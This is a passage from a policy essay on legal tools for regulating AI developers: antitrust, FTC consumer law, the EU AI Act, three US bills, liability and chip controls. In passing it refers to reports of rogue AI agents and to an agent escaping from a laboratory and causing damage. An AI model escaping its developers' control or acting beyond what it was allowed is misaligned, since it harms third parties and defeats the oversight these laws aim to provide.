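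If Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face agreed not to host the model, their agreement would be a group boycott, which can violate section 1. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. They said they were fighting piracy, but the Supreme Court held that this did not justify the boycott. Modern courts judge many boycotts under the more flexible rule of reason, so the cloud companies might win. It would still be legally safer for them to decide separately or wait for a government order, but people would keep downloading the model in the meantime.

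### Rules that do not depend on market share

Several other kinds of law could apply to the mid-sized developer without proof of market power. They differ mainly in whether they apply before or after harm occurs.

| Tool | Whom it covers | When it acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC consumer protection | Most businesses that mislead or unfairly harm consumers | Usually after a product or incident causes concern | Fits harm to consumers better than catastrophe |
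| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including foreign ones | Before and after release | May not reach research and testing before release |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers, with duties that vary by size | Before and after release | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Anyone who wants to release an advanced model | Before release | The regulator could be slow or favour established companies |
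| SAFE AI Act (draft bill) | Frontier developers | During development and after release | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
| Liability | Anyone who wrongfully causes harm | After harm, though the threat works earlier | A developer can't pay for a disaster larger than its assets |
| Chip controls | Anyone who needs many advanced chips, including foreign developers | Before training | Do nothing about existing models and lose force as training gets cheaper |

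The FTC Act, which the FTC uses against unfair methods of competition, also bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" by companies of any size. On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). The investigation had begun that summer (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, called it the first major American regulatory action after the reports of rogue AI agents.

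Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands, each more than 50 pages long, for documents. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency asked about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, and planned to make top executives testify. The same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

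These laws work best when a company has promised something. If a developer advertises a model as secure and knows it isn't, the FTC can call the claim deceptive. The mid-sized developer in the example promised nothing, so the agency would have to argue that the release itself was unfair. It would need to show that the release caused, or was likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid, and that the benefits did not outweigh the injury. The developer would reply that criminals caused the injury. Even if the FTC won, it usually couldn't fine the company for a first violation of this kind, but it would get an order and could seek penalties if the company disobeyed it.

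The EU's AI Act deals with a model's dangers more directly than monopoly law does. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can extend these duties to capable models trained with less than the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, order a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is €15 million for a developer with a turnover of €100 million and €1.5 billion for one with a turnover of €50 billion. But the AI Act's duties mostly depend on a company offering a model in Europe, and the Act exempts some research and testing before that, so it might not cover an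 agent that escaped from a laboratory in California.

### Three bills in Congress

Three US bills would give a federal regulator similar powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from a Senate draft three months earlier. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

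Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the original FRONTIER Act in July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depended on the developer's size. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. Hashim and his co-authors consider it the least prescriptive of the three, because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

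Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is the most direct way to address the risk from the mid-sized developer, since the regulator could refuse approval before anyone downloaded the weights. Schiff had already argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could require every company to have independent monitors.

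The SAFE AI Act would also act before release, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. Its sponsors also want civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

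The 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act's measures take effect is a serious weakness. If the cost of matching a model halves every eight months, a $1 billion model would cost about $210 million to match by then. The regulator would therefore have more developers to deal with than Congress had in mind when it passed the bill. A more basic problem is that none of the three bills was law in early December.

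### Paying for accidents and limiting chips

Liability does not require a regulator to predict what will go wrong. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them, and it knows its own systems better than a regulator does. This incentive weakens when the possible damage exceeds what the company owns, which economists call the judgment-proof problem.

Suppose a developer worth $2 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so its expected loss is only $20 million. Spending $50 million to remove the risk completely would be unprofitable for the developer, although the public would gain far more than that. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between the developer's expected loss and the public's, if insurers were willing to cover such risks.

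Victims would also have to prove what caused their loss. The developer of a private model may have records of what a hacker asked it to do, but a hacker could run an altered copy of an open-weight model on their own computer, and the victim might never learn which model was involved. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would help victims most when a developer's own agent escaped and did the damage.

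Controls on chips are the only one of these tools that can stop a foreign developer from training a dangerous model. Critics say the controls also encourage China to build its own chips. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the regulatory adviser Eric Miller argues that Beijing began putting billions of dollars into its chip industry after the American controls of 2022. China's national chip fund dates from 2014, so the controls did not start this effort, but they probably made it more urgent. If so, controls give governments some time but make later controls less effective.

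### Whether licensing would protect the leaders

Miller mainly objects that safety rules would protect Anthropic from competition. In June 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that the government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller replies that only rich companies could afford such tests, that a ten-person start-up could not cope with complicated compliance rules, and that restrictions on open models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic. He compares this to drug companies designing an approval process that makers of generic drugs can't afford.

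The cost argument is strong against a rule that covers everyone. A $10 million test adds 1 percent to the cost of a $1 billion model, but it makes a $1 million model eleven times as expensive. Lawmakers can largely fix this by covering only the most capable models or by paying for the tests with public money. A ten-person company that adapts an approved model for dentists would then need no licence of its own.

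Exempting developers because they are small is a riskier solution. The mid-sized developer in the example might escape the strictest duties, even though its model could help someone attack a hospital as easily as a larger company's could. A threshold based on what a model can do fits the danger better. It would stop some small developers from releasing their models, so Miller is right that effective licensing would remove some competition. Accepting that loss is reasonable if the models are dangerous enough.

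The claim that safety rules are mainly a scheme by the leading companies is less convincing. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory independent audits and binding standards set by the government, "not AI companies". Two of the signers, Consumer Reports and Public Knowledge, have no AI business to protect, and Public Knowledge also wants a ban on self-preferencing by large platforms.

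Anthropic's lobbying also complicates the accusation. A draft bill that the company had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Hashim worries that a weak law would prevent Congress from passing a stronger one later. A leading company can benefit from rules that are too lenient as well as from rules that its competitors can't afford to follow, so lawmakers should be suspicious of both.

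If licensing leaves only a few companies selling the best models, antitrust law will not stop each of them from charging high prices, since even a monopolist may do that under *Trinko*. Courts may also be slower to intervene in disputes over access if a regulator already supervises the industry. Congress would therefore have to use the licensing law itself to address the harm to competition, for example by requiring licensed developers to serve business customers on fair terms unless they have a safety reason to refuse.
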